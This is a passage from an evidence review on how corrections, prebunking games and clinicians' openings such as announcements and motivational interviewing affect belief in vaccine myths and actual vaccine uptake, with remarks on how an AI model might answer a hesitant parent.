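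Chan, Albarracín and two colleagues had reported much larger effects in an earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), which covered 52 effect sizes and 6,878 people. Misinformation raised false beliefs by *d* = 2.41 to 3.08, corrections reduced them by 1.14 to 1.33, and the persistence of misinformation after correction was 0.75 to 1.06. *Debunking* defined the "debunking effect" as the difference between people who saw a correction and people who saw only the false claim. The 0.19 reported in 2023 measures a different quantity under the same name, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.14 from 2017.

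If we apply the 2023 method to the 2017 figures and take half the difference between correction and persistence, the large debunking effect shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.29, depending on which ends of the two ranges we use. This is rough arithmetic with published averages, not a reanalysis, but it suggests that the pooled figure would have looked poor for corrections in general, not only for corrections about science.

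The gap between the 2017 correction effects and the 0.39 for science is also real, and the most likely reason is what people believed beforehand. In many laboratory studies, researchers invent an event such as a warehouse fire, tell participants something false about its cause, and retract it minutes later. Participants have no earlier opinion and no stake in the answer, so the false claim raises belief greatly and leaves a lot for the correction to remove. A parent who doubts the flu vaccine may have heard the myth for years and may remember a cousin who fell ill after the injection, which is a lot for a single paragraph of correction to overcome.

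### What makes a correction work better

Chan and Albarracín's 2023 analysis found that corrections worked better when they were detailed, when people probably already knew both sides of the issue, and when the issue was not politically polarised. Corrections worked less well on health than on other scientific topics. These are comparisons between studies, which differ in many ways at once. If health researchers measure persistence more often, for example, health corrections would look weaker in the pooled scores even if they worked equally well. Findings that direct experiments also support deserve more trust.

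Van der Linden and colleagues cite both experiments and the 2017 meta-analysis for their view that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. The meta-analysis complicates this slightly, because it linked detailed corrections to larger correction effects but also to more persistence of the misinformation. That pattern would arise if researchers wrote longer corrections for more persuasive falsehoods, so it is weak evidence that detail does harm.

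The most useful kind of detail seems to be an alternative explanation. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. If the reports gave no other cause, many readers still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less often if the reports offered arson as the cause.

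The flu myth has the same structure. If a parent saw a relative start coughing after a vaccination, telling them that the vaccine can't cause flu removes their only explanation for the cough. Mentioning the season's other viruses gives them a new one. Explaining where the false claim came from appears to be less useful. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found no evidence that corrections worked better when they attributed the claim to deliberate deception or to an honest mistake. An assistant probably gains little by telling the parent who started the rumour.

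A correction can also address the style of argument instead of the claim. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared the two approaches in six experiments with 1,773 participants, published in 2019. Participants followed a discussion in which a speaker argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. In some versions an advocate for science answered with facts about the topic, and in others the advocate exposed the speaker's technique, such as quoting fake experts, citing only favourable studies or demanding impossible standards. If a speaker insists that vaccines must be completely safe, the advocate could describe their safety record or point out that no medical product is completely safe.

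The speaker did the most damage to attitudes and intentions when nobody replied. Either kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that combining them worked better. They also saw no backfire, even among groups they had expected to be more resistant, such as US conservatives. Since the same few techniques recur across topics, an advocate can learn to recognise them without mastering every subject.

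These experiments measured effects on the audience, though, not on the person making the argument. An assistant could reasonably use a technique rebuttal when a parent asks about a video they have watched, but telling parents that their own worry is a known technique of science denial would likely insult them.

### Source, polarisation and order

The evidence on who should deliver a correction is mixed. Walter and colleagues found that corrections had larger effects when they came from experts than from non-experts. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Brief corrections from other social media users reduced belief slightly in Brazil and India, often not significantly, and even less in the United Kingdom. The effects could have been weak because the corrections were short or because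 they came from non-experts. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrections worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user. In another experiment, an uncivil correction worked as well as a polite one. An assistant still has reason to be polite, since people can leave a conversation they dislike.

How a correction presents the state of the evidence may matter more. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports a preregistered experiment in which corrections presented as fact-checks were more effective than those presented as scientific disagreements. This gives an assistant a reason to avoid saying "some scientists disagree" when the evidence is as clear as it is on the flu myth. The phrase would also mislead the parent about how settled the question is.

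Polarisation plausibly makes misinformation harder to correct, because accepting a correction on a polarised issue means siding with one's opponents. It is less clear whether health misinformation is harder to correct than political misinformation. Van der Linden and colleagues call the findings mixed and mention an earlier meta-analysis which suggested that health misinformation might be easier to correct, since fewer health beliefs are tied to political identity. Beliefs about vaccines may have become more tied to political identity during the pandemic, and so harder to correct.

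It may also matter whether a false claim is good or bad news, but here too the studies conflict. The 2023 meta-analysis found that corrections worked better for negative topics. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19* tested corrected articles about a hospital and found the reverse. On a scale of readers' impressions where zero meant no remaining influence, corrected bad news scored 0.47 and still hurt the hospital's reputation. Corrected good news scored −0.53, which means readers overcorrected. Together they averaged −0.01 because the effects offset each other. A claim that a vaccine makes people ill is bad news about the vaccine, so some of its influence could well survive a correction.

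Communicators have argued about the order of a correction. Supporters of the popular "truth sandwich" state the fact, then the myth, then the fact again, hoping to avoid opening or closing with the myth. Experiments give little reason to think the order matters much. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with different materials, in which format made no considerable difference as long as the correction contained the key ingredients. An assistant can put the fact first if that reads well, but when a parent has just stated the myth, answering it directly will often be more natural.

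Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers should worry more about reaching the people who hold the false belief. Published fact-checks have a serious weakness in this respect, because people inclined to believe a claim tend to avoid corrections of it. An assistant is better placed to reach them, at least when a parent brings up the myth unprompted.

### How long corrections last

Corrections lose their effect as people forget them, and people may also forget that a correction came from a credible source. How quickly the effect fades is uncertain. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which some benefit remained for up to two years, but in the vaccine replication described earlier, the benefit was no longer statistically clear after a week.

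Van der Linden and colleagues think repeated fact-checks may be particularly effective. An assistant could explain the point again when the parent returns to the subject in October, without treating the question as a sign of stubbornness. Raising vaccines in unrelated conversations would be harder to defend, because the parent has not asked about them.

### From corrected beliefs to vaccinations

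The evidence on vaccine uptake is less encouraging. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Meta-Analysis Pinpoints What Vaccination Intervention Strategies Different Countries Should Adopt* describes a 2024 analysis by Sicong Liu, Albarracín and colleagues of 88 randomised trials with 1,628,768 participants in 17 countries. They compared seven strategies: better access, reminders, incentives, information, correction of misinformation, efforts to increase motivation, and practical skills training. Overall, the interventions multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.5 (confidence interval 1.27 to 1.77). Neither giving information nor correcting misinformation had a detectable effect on vaccination rates.

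Odds are the number of people who get vaccinated divided by the number who do not. If 40 of every 100 people in a control group get the vaccine, the odds are 40 to 60, and multiplying them by 1.5 raises the number vaccinated to 50. Better access, such as bringing vaccines to homes and workplaces, tripled the odds, which would raise the number from 40 to about 67. Incentives had a small effect.

This is weak evidence about corrections, because few researchers have tested their effect on vaccine uptake. *How to tackle vaccine misinformation*, from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, summarises a review of 34 studies of ways to counter vaccine misinformation, 25 of them randomised trials. Many measured people's intentions to get vaccinated, but none directly measured how many did. The 88-trial analysis therefore probably included few tests of corrections and could easily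 have missed a modest benefit.

A larger review has since found a benefit from information. Davies, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Recipient-focused interventions to increase vaccine uptake in high and upper-middle income countries*, searched nine databases and analysed 223 trials. They criticise the 88-trial analysis for its basic literature search. They found that education alone multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.33 (95% credible interval 1.19 to 1.49), which would raise vaccinations from 40 to about 47 per 100 people. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right.

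Education in this review includes letters, leaflets, media campaigns and face-to-face advice. A letter can raise uptake by telling people they are eligible, without correcting any false belief. In a follow-up, *Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake*, Davies, Davies and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the components of interventions in 237 trials. Among adults, including information about safety or effectiveness multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.15, compared with an otherwise identical intervention. The interval ran from 0.99 to 1.32, so the benefit is likely but not certain. An effect of this size would raise vaccinations from 40 to about 43 per 100 people.

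Even this result concerns general information about the vaccine, so no large analysis has yet isolated how correcting a specific myth affects uptake. The correction effect of 0.39 measures belief, and changes in belief or intention may not lead to vaccination. In a trial reported in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), official written material on the HPV vaccine raised parents' intentions to vaccinate for at least 45 days but did not detectably increase the vaccinations they reported.

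The evidence for practical help is stronger. In the 2026 analysis, help with scheduling an appointment multiplied adults' odds of vaccination by 1.38 (1.06 to 1.78), and extended opportunities to get the vaccine multiplied them by 1.63 (1.35 to 2.00). A parent who has heard why the flu myth is false and still wants the vaccine for their daughter may benefit more from the address of a clinic that opens on Saturdays than from more explanation about viruses.

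## Warning people before they meet a vaccine myth

Corrections usually leave part of a false belief in place, and their effect fades. Some researchers therefore try to prepare people before they encounter a false claim, an approach called prebunking. Most prebunks are based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Seeing a weak version of a misleading argument, along with the reasons it is wrong, should help people resist the full version later.

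A prebunk of the flu myth might start by warning the parent that they will probably hear people say the vaccine gave them flu. It would then give a weakened example, such as a mention of someone who started coughing three days after the injection, told too briefly to be very persuasive. It would immediately refute the example with facts about what the vaccine contains and which other viruses circulate that season. If a cousin later tells the parent the same story in full, the parent has already heard the answer. The warning is meant to motivate the parent to listen more critically by leading them to expect misleading claims.

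Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish prebunks that deal with one claim from prebunks that teach people to spot misleading techniques, such as the fake experts and one-sided evidence in Schmid and Betsch's experiments. A prebunk of one claim gives parents facts but does little to protect them from the next myth. Training in techniques could help with claims nobody has predicted, but parents don't learn from it what is in the vaccine. Spotting a technique also gives them only a clue that something may be wrong. Most lists of misleading techniques include emotional storytelling, but Horne and colleagues used a mother's emotional account of measles to promote vaccination.

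### The same article, read before or after

*Prevention is better than cure* (Jolley and Douglas, 2017) is often cited as a study of prebunking on vaccines. Jolley and Douglas wrote one article arguing that vaccines do harm and that the authorities hide it, and a rebuttal arguing that vaccines are safe. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 260 US adults to read the conspiracy article, the rebuttal, both (in one order or the other), or nothing. Participants then imagined having an eight-month-old daughter and said how likely they were to vaccinate her against an invented disease. The second experiment, with 175 people, kept only the three groups that read the conspiracy article.

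| What people read | Belief in vaccine conspiracies (1–7), first / second experiment | Intention to vaccinate (1–7), first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy article only | 4.47 / 3.61 | 4.42 / 5.16 |
| Rebuttal, then conspiracy article | 3.94 / 2.76 | 5.04 / 6.05 |
| Conspiracy article, then rebuttal | 4.23 / 3.19 | 4.80 / 5.58 |
| Rebuttal only | 3.38 / – | 5.60 / – |
| Nothing | 3.83 / – | 5.50 / – |

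In both experiments, people who read the rebuttal first believed the conspiracy theories significantly less, and were more willing to vaccinate Sophie, than people who read only the conspiracy article. When the rebuttal came second, people did not differ significantly from those who read only the conspiracy article. Jolley and Douglas concluded that conspiracy theories may be hard to correct once people have absorbed them.

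The data don't fully support that conclusion. The later rebuttal moved every average in the right direction, and its effect on belief works out at about *d* = 0.3 in each experiment, not far below the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín estimated for corrections of science misinformation. With just over 50 people per group, an experiment would fail to detect an effect of 0.39 about half the time, so the result is consistent with the wider evidence that later corrections lower belief.

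Jolley and Douglas also did not compare the "before" and "after" groups directly. In a rough calculation combining the published averages from both experiments, belief was 0.35 points lower when the rebuttal came first (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.63), and intention was 0.38 points higher (−0.03 to 0.80). Giving the rebuttal first therefore probably helps, though giving it second is still of some use.

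The rebuttal also lacked a warning and a point-by-point answer to the conspiracy article, so it was not a full prebunk. Jolley and Douglas suggest adding both. The rebuttal included the claim that fewer than 0.005% of vaccinated people had ever had an adverse reaction, which an assistant could not honestly repeat because sore arms alone are far more common.

Douglas's group later tried a different message on a real vaccine. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting fire with fire*, recruited 720 US users of Reddit in January 2022. Some read that Russia, China and Iran had secretly coordinated to spread conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines, either before or after an article promoting such theories. The message did not change belief in the theories or willingness to accept a vaccine in either order. But belief averaged only 1.5 out of 7, and even the conspiracy article alone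 had no detectable effect, so there was almost no harm for the message to prevent. Their second experiment, on climate change, had 1,077 participants and also tested a standard prebunk. Neither message reduced belief in climate conspiracy theories.

### What the meta-analyses measure

Reviews of many studies are more favourable, though the average effects are mostly small. In a 2023 review of ways to reduce conspiracy beliefs, inoculation had medium to large effects, according to Scientific American. Van der Linden and colleagues say the same review found larger effects for prebunking than for debunking.

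A meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, also from 2023, covered misinformation more broadly. Biddlestone and colleagues report its estimated effect of inoculation on people's ability to tell credible from misleading information as *d* = 0.20. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* (Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues, 2026) summarises the meta-analysis's findings on health, from 15 studies with 6,732 participants. Inoculation made misinformation seem less credible and reduced people's intention to share it, without changing how credible they found accurate information.

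Trials of prebunking often ask people to judge posts or headlines they have never seen, while trials of corrections ask whether people still believe a particular claim. The difference between the 0.20 for prebunking and the 0.39 for corrections therefore doesn't show that corrections work twice as well.

Another meta-analysis found that checking the facts of a particular conspiracy theory tended to work better than teaching general rules of scepticism. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes this analysis, in which Lukasz Stasielowicz examined 56 samples and found an average effect of 0.16 for interventions of all kinds against conspiracy beliefs. Most of the studies measured beliefs only immediately after the intervention, and many had a high risk of bias.

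### Better judgement or more suspicion

Prebunking could make people reject more misinformation simply by making them suspicious of everything. A parent might then doubt the flu myth and the CDC's page about it equally. To check for this, researchers use signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as a plane never misses one but raises many false alarms.

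The theory separates discrimination, the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, from response bias, a general lean towards one answer. If *H* is the share of false headlines that someone calls false, and *F* is the share of true headlines that the person wrongly calls false, then

discrimination: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher *d′* means that a person tells true headlines from false ones better. A positive *c* means that they lean towards calling headlines true, and a negative *c* that they lean towards calling them false. Suppose a person judges 100 false and 100 true headlines about vaccines.

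| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Correct out of 200 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| After training that improves judgement | 80 | 8 | 172 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

A researcher who counted only the false headlines would report the same success for both kinds of training, a rise from 60 to 80. But the suspicious person is no more accurate than before, and would probably be less accurate outside the laboratory. If only 50 of every 1,000 headlines were false, that person would reject 10 more false headlines than before, but also 190 more true ones.

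In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments that proponents of inoculation games had run. They found that players became more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. The following year, a separate team, Hoes and colleagues, found a similar shift in new data they had collected.

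Van der Linden and colleagues respond that general scepticism may partly come from how researchers design the tests, because people grow warier when a test contains more false items than true ones. They also cite evidence that telling people how well they did reduces this scepticism.

The largest reply so far is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling true headlines from false ones without adding response bias. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false headlines in those experiments shared some obvious sign of being false, people could learn to spot it without getting better at judging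 real news.

This concern is reasonable, and one of the recent vaccine trials bears on it.

### Recent trials on vaccines

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised trials of *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute online game, with 2,326 Americans. Players meet four characters, each with a favourite technique: emotional stories, fake expertise, the idea that natural things are always better, and conspiracy theories. Players fight the characters in one version of the game and help them spread misinformation in the other.

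Players were better than a control group at telling manipulative posts about vaccines from other posts. The effect was *d* = 0.31 in the version of the game where they fought misinformation and *d* = 0.16 in the other version. Ratings of non-manipulative posts did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the game made players more suspicious of posts in general.

In the third trial, headlines varied separately in whether they were true and whether they used a manipulation technique. The game raised the share of techniques that people identified correctly from 47% to 53%, but did not detectably improve their ability to judge whether headlines were true. Appel and colleagues say they would expect this, because the game teaches signs of manipulation and not facts about vaccines. A friend who calmly remarks that the flu vaccine gave them flu is using none of the four techniques, except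 perhaps a very mild anecdote, so the game would offer little protection against the remark.

Vasiliadis and colleagues had less success with *Cranky Uncle – Vaccine*, a game in which a cartoon uncle uses misleading arguments and a health worker supplies the facts. They randomly assigned 198 Arabic speakers in Australia to play it or to watch a video about climate change. Afterwards, players averaged 67.9 out of 100 for vaccine attitudes and the control group averaged 67.7, a difference of 0.2 (95% confidence interval −3.3 to 3.8). Three weeks later there was still no clear difference in attitudes or in how well people recognised misinformation.

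Earlier evaluations of the game in several African countries found improvements, but they compared the same players before and after, with no control group. In the Australian trial, attitudes averaged 61.8 at the start, so both groups rose by about six points. Without a control group, the game would have appeared to cause a gain that also occurred among people who watched a video about the climate. The trial also has weaknesses, since 26 of the 100 people assigned to the game dropped out before finishing it and the researchers had to write their own questions about misinformation.

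*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment on another health topic, breast cancer screening. Iles and colleagues had 854 women read misinformation about screening. A message shown beforehand, explaining five common features of misinformation, reduced the harm to their attitudes and intentions.

No trial described here measured whether people got vaccinated. *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Uptake, Illness and Economic Burden, and Vaccine Information Exposure* (2026) proposes short prebunks of flu myths in clinics and pharmacies, and says researchers should test whether they increase vaccination, not only whether they change attitudes or knowledge.

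There is even less evidence on prebunks written by AI. In Gullison and Fu's *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (2025), people compared original vaccine messages with versions that ChatGPT had reworked. They rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more persuasive, especially the longer ones, but the messages promoted vaccines and did not warn about a myth. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also describes a system by Malek and colleagues that detects misinformation and generates replies to it. They ran it on stored COVID-19 data and did not test whether the replies affected anyone's behaviour.

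### How long the protection lasts

Van der Linden and colleagues report that the effects of inoculation have lasted at least a week, and sometimes three months or more when people received short reminders. How long the effects last may depend on the form of the prebunk. Appel and colleagues cite a comparison in which a game and infographics worked about equally well at first, but only the game still had a significant effect after a week. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) calls the effects of inoculation relatively stable but cites newer studies that raise doubts about simple warnings and labels. A few sentences from an assistant are closer to an infographic or a label than to a 15-minute game, so they may well protect people only briefly.

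### How experts rank prebunking

In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues write that prebunking "should be the first line of defense", starting at an early age and with regular boosters. They also recommend repeated, detailed debunking through sources people trust. They don't intend either method to work alone, and advise combining corrections with methods already known to change health behaviour, such as counselling and incentives.

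Sander van der Linden, the statement's lead author, is a leading proponent of inoculation and a co-author of the 33-experiment reanalysis. But Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, who mainly study corrections, also approved the ranking, so it is more than one researcher's preference. Still, the statement's final recommendation asks for funding partly because researchers "have yet to compare" the outcomes of the different interventions, so the ranking looks more like a judgement about public health strategy than a finding that prebunking works better. The ranking makes sense for a health agency that can reach millions of people before a rumour spreads, but an assistant usually hears about a myth from someone who already believes it.

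### When an assistant could warn someone

Appel and colleagues cite research suggesting that psychological inoculation can still help people who have already encountered a piece of misinformation. But once a parent has said that the flu vaccine gives people flu, it is too late to prebunk that claim, and refuting it is a correction.

The best opportunity probably comes when a parent asks what to expect after the vaccination. The assistant can mention the usual side effects and the season's other viruses, which answers the question and explains a later cough before the parent blames the vaccine for it. Another good opportunity comes when a parent is about to read a forum or watch a video about vaccine dangers and asks what to look out for. Describing general misleading techniques is useful then, because the assistant can't know which claims will come up.

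A warning is harder to justify when the parent has asked only where the nearest clinic is. If they have never heard the claim that the vaccine causes flu, a warning introduces it, and may also suggest that the assistant expects them to be gullible. Van der Linden and colleagues advise against repeating misinformation except to correct it. They also note that prebunking depends on people choosing to take part, which someone asking for an address has not done.

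The risk that a warning will plant a doubt seems fairly small. In the first experiment by Jolley and Douglas, people who read only the rebuttal were about as willing to vaccinate as people who read nothing, and they believed the conspiracy theories less. Many people also judge vaccine claims well without help. Barajas and John asked 372 US adults to sort 17 true and 17 false headlines about COVID-19 vaccines, and participants were highly accurate, with no bias towards answering "true" or "false". The better reason to hold back the warning is that the parent asked for something else and most likely doesn't need it.

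The wording matters too, because a warning can protect a false belief as easily as a true one. Scientific American mentions a study in which inoculation stopped working after a promoter of a conspiracy theory warned people against it. An assistant that tells a parent to distrust anyone who criticises vaccines would be using the same method, and the parent might then dismiss a real safety report. The assistant would be more respectful if it named the particular claim, gave the evidence against it and said where the parent can check, so that the parent can still judge the next argument on its merits.

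## Announcing a vaccine or opening a conversation in the clinic

Corrections and prebunks address a parent's beliefs. Clinicians can also change how they bring up a vaccine, before the parent has said anything about it. A nurse might tell the parent in the earlier example, "Your daughter is due for her flu vaccine today." Researchers call this a presumptive opening because it assumes the child will have the vaccine. In a participatory opening, the nurse would instead ask, "What would you like to do about the flu vaccine?"

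Several trials of these methods counted vaccinations, which most research on corrections does not do. The methods also raise an ethical problem, because an opening that increases uptake without giving the parent a new reason to vaccinate may be relying on the parent's reluctance to object.

### What the recorded visits found

The distinction comes from papers published in 2013 and 2015, in which the paediatrician Douglas Opel and colleagues analysed films of routine check-ups. *Provider Self-Disclosure During the Childhood Vaccine Discussion* appears to describe the same project. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers in the Seattle area filmed visits with 23 clinicians at 16 clinics, for children aged 1 to 19 months. They recruited extra parents who had scored high on a questionnaire about vaccine doubts.

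*Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) summarises results showing that fewer parents voiced resistance after a presumptive opening, and that parents had higher odds of accepting every recommended vaccine by the end of the visit. But parents were less satisfied after presumptive openings than after participatory ones, according to *Exploration of Vaccination Attitudes Among Parents and Caregivers*.

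Some accounts exaggerate the size of the difference. ContagionLive (2026) quotes researchers who cite the 2013 paper for the claim that presumptive openings go with vaccine uptake "over 17-fold higher", but that paper measured spoken resistance, not uptake. Uptake could be 17 times higher only if fewer than 6% of parents accepted vaccines after a participatory opening, which is hard to believe. The figure makes more sense as a ratio of odds. If 20 of every 100 parents resisted after an announcement, multiplying the odds by 17 would mean that about 81 resisted after a question, which is still a large difference but only about four times as many parents.

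The recordings can't show that the opening caused the difference, because clinicians chose their own words. A doctor who remembers arguing with a parent at the last visit may well open with a cautious question instead of announcing the vaccine. Participatory openings would then be more common with resistant parents even if they did nothing to cause the resistance. Adjusting for parents' questionnaire scores helps, but a score doesn't capture everything a doctor knows about a family. With so few clinicians, the personal style of two or three could also affect the results.

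### The North Carolina trial

Noel Brewer and colleagues tested the two approaches in a randomised trial of training for clinicians who offer the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. They published the main result in 2017. US guidelines recommend the vaccine at age 11 or 12, and the state's vaccination registry listed 17,173 patients of that age at the thirty clinics in the trial. Clinicians at ten clinics received one hour of training in announcements, those at another ten received one hour of training in conversations, and those at the remaining ten received no training.

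In the training described in *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* (Malo, Hall and colleagues, 2018), clinicians in the announcement group practised saying that the child was due for the meningitis, HPV and whooping cough vaccines and would get them at the end of the visit. The conversation group practised talking about the vaccines' benefits and then asking, "What questions do you have?" This is a milder invitation than asking parents what they want to do. Both groups learned to handle worries by asking for the main concern, acknowledging it without judgement, expressing commitment to the child's health, and explaining the science.

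The share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started HPV vaccination rose 5.4 percentage points more with announcement training than with no training (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7), or about one extra adolescent in every 19. Conversation training produced no clear gain.

This trial is much better evidence than the recordings, but clinics could have accepted or declined according to the training on offer, because the researchers randomised 150 eligible clinics before recruiting ten to each group. The trial also tested trainings rather than the openings themselves, and clinicians did not stick to one opening. Malo and colleagues asked them how often they used each, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

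| | Announcements | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, both groups | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| One month after announcement training | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| One month after conversation training | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The conversation training mostly taught clinicians to do what they were already doing, and these clinicians, like those trained to make announcements, made more announcements afterwards than before. The trial is therefore good evidence for teaching announcements but weaker evidence that conversations don't work.

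### Why announcements might work

An announcement may work by setting a default. The appointment will end with a vaccination unless the parent objects, so a parent with no strong view doesn't have to do anything. It may also work by implying a norm. Naming the HPV vaccine between two uncontroversial ones presents it as an ordinary part of being 11, and parents may reasonably infer that most families accept it and that the doctor expects them to accept it too.

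Announcements may also work because they change what the clinician says. In a national survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 27% of US paediatricians and family doctors did not strongly recommend the HPV vaccine, and about half did not recommend same-day vaccination. Giving clinicians a standard sentence to say could fix both problems. If that is why announcements work, they would help less with vaccines that doctors already recommend firmly.

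Time may matter as well. Clinicians estimated that discussing the HPV vaccine took them 3.8 minutes before training and 3.2 minutes a month later. Those trained in announcements were more likely to say that the method saved time (4.2 versus 3.7 on a five-point scale) and felt more confident about answering concerns (4.8 versus 4.4). Malo and colleagues suspect that clinicians used announcements more because they found them easier. Better recommendations seem a somewhat less likely explanation, since the two groups ended up rating their own recommendations about equally.

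All of this comes from clinicians' self-reports. Nobody asked the parents why they had agreed, so the trial cannot show how many were convinced and how many simply went along.

### After the announcement

Some parents do object or ask a question, and *Easing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Hesitancy* (Shah, Calo and colleagues, 2021) tested online what the doctor should say next. In the experiment, 1,196 US parents watched a video of a paediatrician announcing that a child was due for vaccines. Some then saw her address a topic, usually one they had said they wanted to know about. In one version she said, "I hear you", and explained briefly that HPV can cause cancer in both men and women and that the vaccine prevents many of these cancers. Other parents saw her urge them to have the child vaccinated that day, and the rest saw both follow-up videos or neither.

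Addressing the concern lowered hesitancy from 2.97 to 2.71 on a five-point scale, or about *d* = 0.2. Parents reported whether they wanted, planned and were likely to get the vaccine for their child, so the scale measured intention. Urging made the recommendation seem stronger but had no detectable effect on hesitancy (2.79 with it, 2.89 without), though a small benefit is possible. Shah and colleagues concluded that clinicians could treat the urging as optional.

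Every parent saw the announcement, so the experiment could not test whether announcements work. The parents were also at home, with no real appointment and no doctor waiting for an answer, which makes the result more relevant to an assistant than to a clinic.

### How motivational interviewing works

Motivational interviewing takes longer and starts from the parent's own reasons. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, originally for people with drug or alcohol problems, who often both want and don't want to change. Counsellors build a relationship, agree on a topic, draw out the person's own reasons for change and, if the person is ready, help plan it. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists five skills: asking open questions, affirming, listening reflectively,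 summarising, and giving information or advice only with permission.

Suppose a parent tells a nurse that the flu vaccine gives people flu. The nurse might ask what the parent has seen or heard, and learn about a cousin who fell ill three days after the injection. "So you're worried the same thing could happen to your daughter," the nurse says, and then asks, "Would it be all right if I told you what we know about that?" The parent agrees, so the nurse explains that the vaccine can't cause flu and that other viruses circulate in the same months, then asks what the parent thinks. The parent is still unsure, but mentions that the daughter missed a week of school with flu last winter. The nurse sums up both the worry and this reason for vaccinating, and asks what the parent would like to do. If the parent declines, the nurse says the offer stays open.

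The nurse still gives the full correction, but first asks a question and requests permission. A clinician can also acknowledge a worry without agreeing with a falsehood. In a sample conversation in *Communicating with parents about vaccination*, a mother says that the diseases vaccines prevent are not much of a problem for healthy children. The clinician agrees that most children recover, which is true, then adds that 9 in every 100 children with measles get pneumonia.

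### Trials on maternity wards

The longest-running research on motivational interviewing for vaccines comes from Quebec, where Arnaud Gagneur and colleagues offered mothers a session of about 20 minutes in the day or two after birth. Their first study, PromoVac, described in a 2018 paper, included 1,140 infants whose mothers had a session and 1,249 whose mothers the team had not approached. Their second study, PromoVaQ, randomised 2,695 parents at four hospitals to a session or usual care, which included a brochure. *Améliorer les couvertures vaccinales par l'entretien motivationnel*, a conference presentation (Gagneur, 2016), reports the randomised comparison for two of the four hospitals.

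| Fully vaccinated at | PromoVac: session / no session | PromoVaQ, two hospitals: session / usual care |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91.3% / 88.1% | 88.7% / 83.7% |
| 5 months | 83.2% / 78.3% | 83.6% / 81.3% |
| 7 months | 75.9% / 68.6% | 80.0% / 73.8% |

PromoVac was not randomised. Infants in the comparison group were three times as likely to have needed neonatal care, and more of them had older siblings. The difference in siblings probably made the sessions look more effective, because infants with older siblings were about 11% less likely to be fully vaccinated at seven months in the study's coverage data. Gagneur and colleagues argue instead that it could have hidden part of the benefit, because mothers who already have a child are keener to vaccinate. After adjustment, the gain at seven months shrinks from 7.3 points to between five and six.

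The randomised PromoVaQ trial found a gain in vaccination coverage of about six percentage points at seven months. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 11 points. The gain at five months was not statistically significant. The team designed the trial to compare coverage at 24 months, but the figures Gagneur presented stop at seven months and leave out half of the hospitals.

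The most quoted PromoVaQ result is less reliable. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of parents who would "certainly" vaccinate rose from 78% to 90% after the session. Only parents who had received the session got the second questionnaire, so this figure has no control group. Some parents may also have answered more favourably to please someone who had just spent 20 minutes being kind to them.

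Quebec made the sessions a province-wide programme in 2018. Santé publique France, the French public health agency, reports that in the programme's first year, among more than 40,000 parents, hesitancy fell by 30% and intention to vaccinate rose by 10%.

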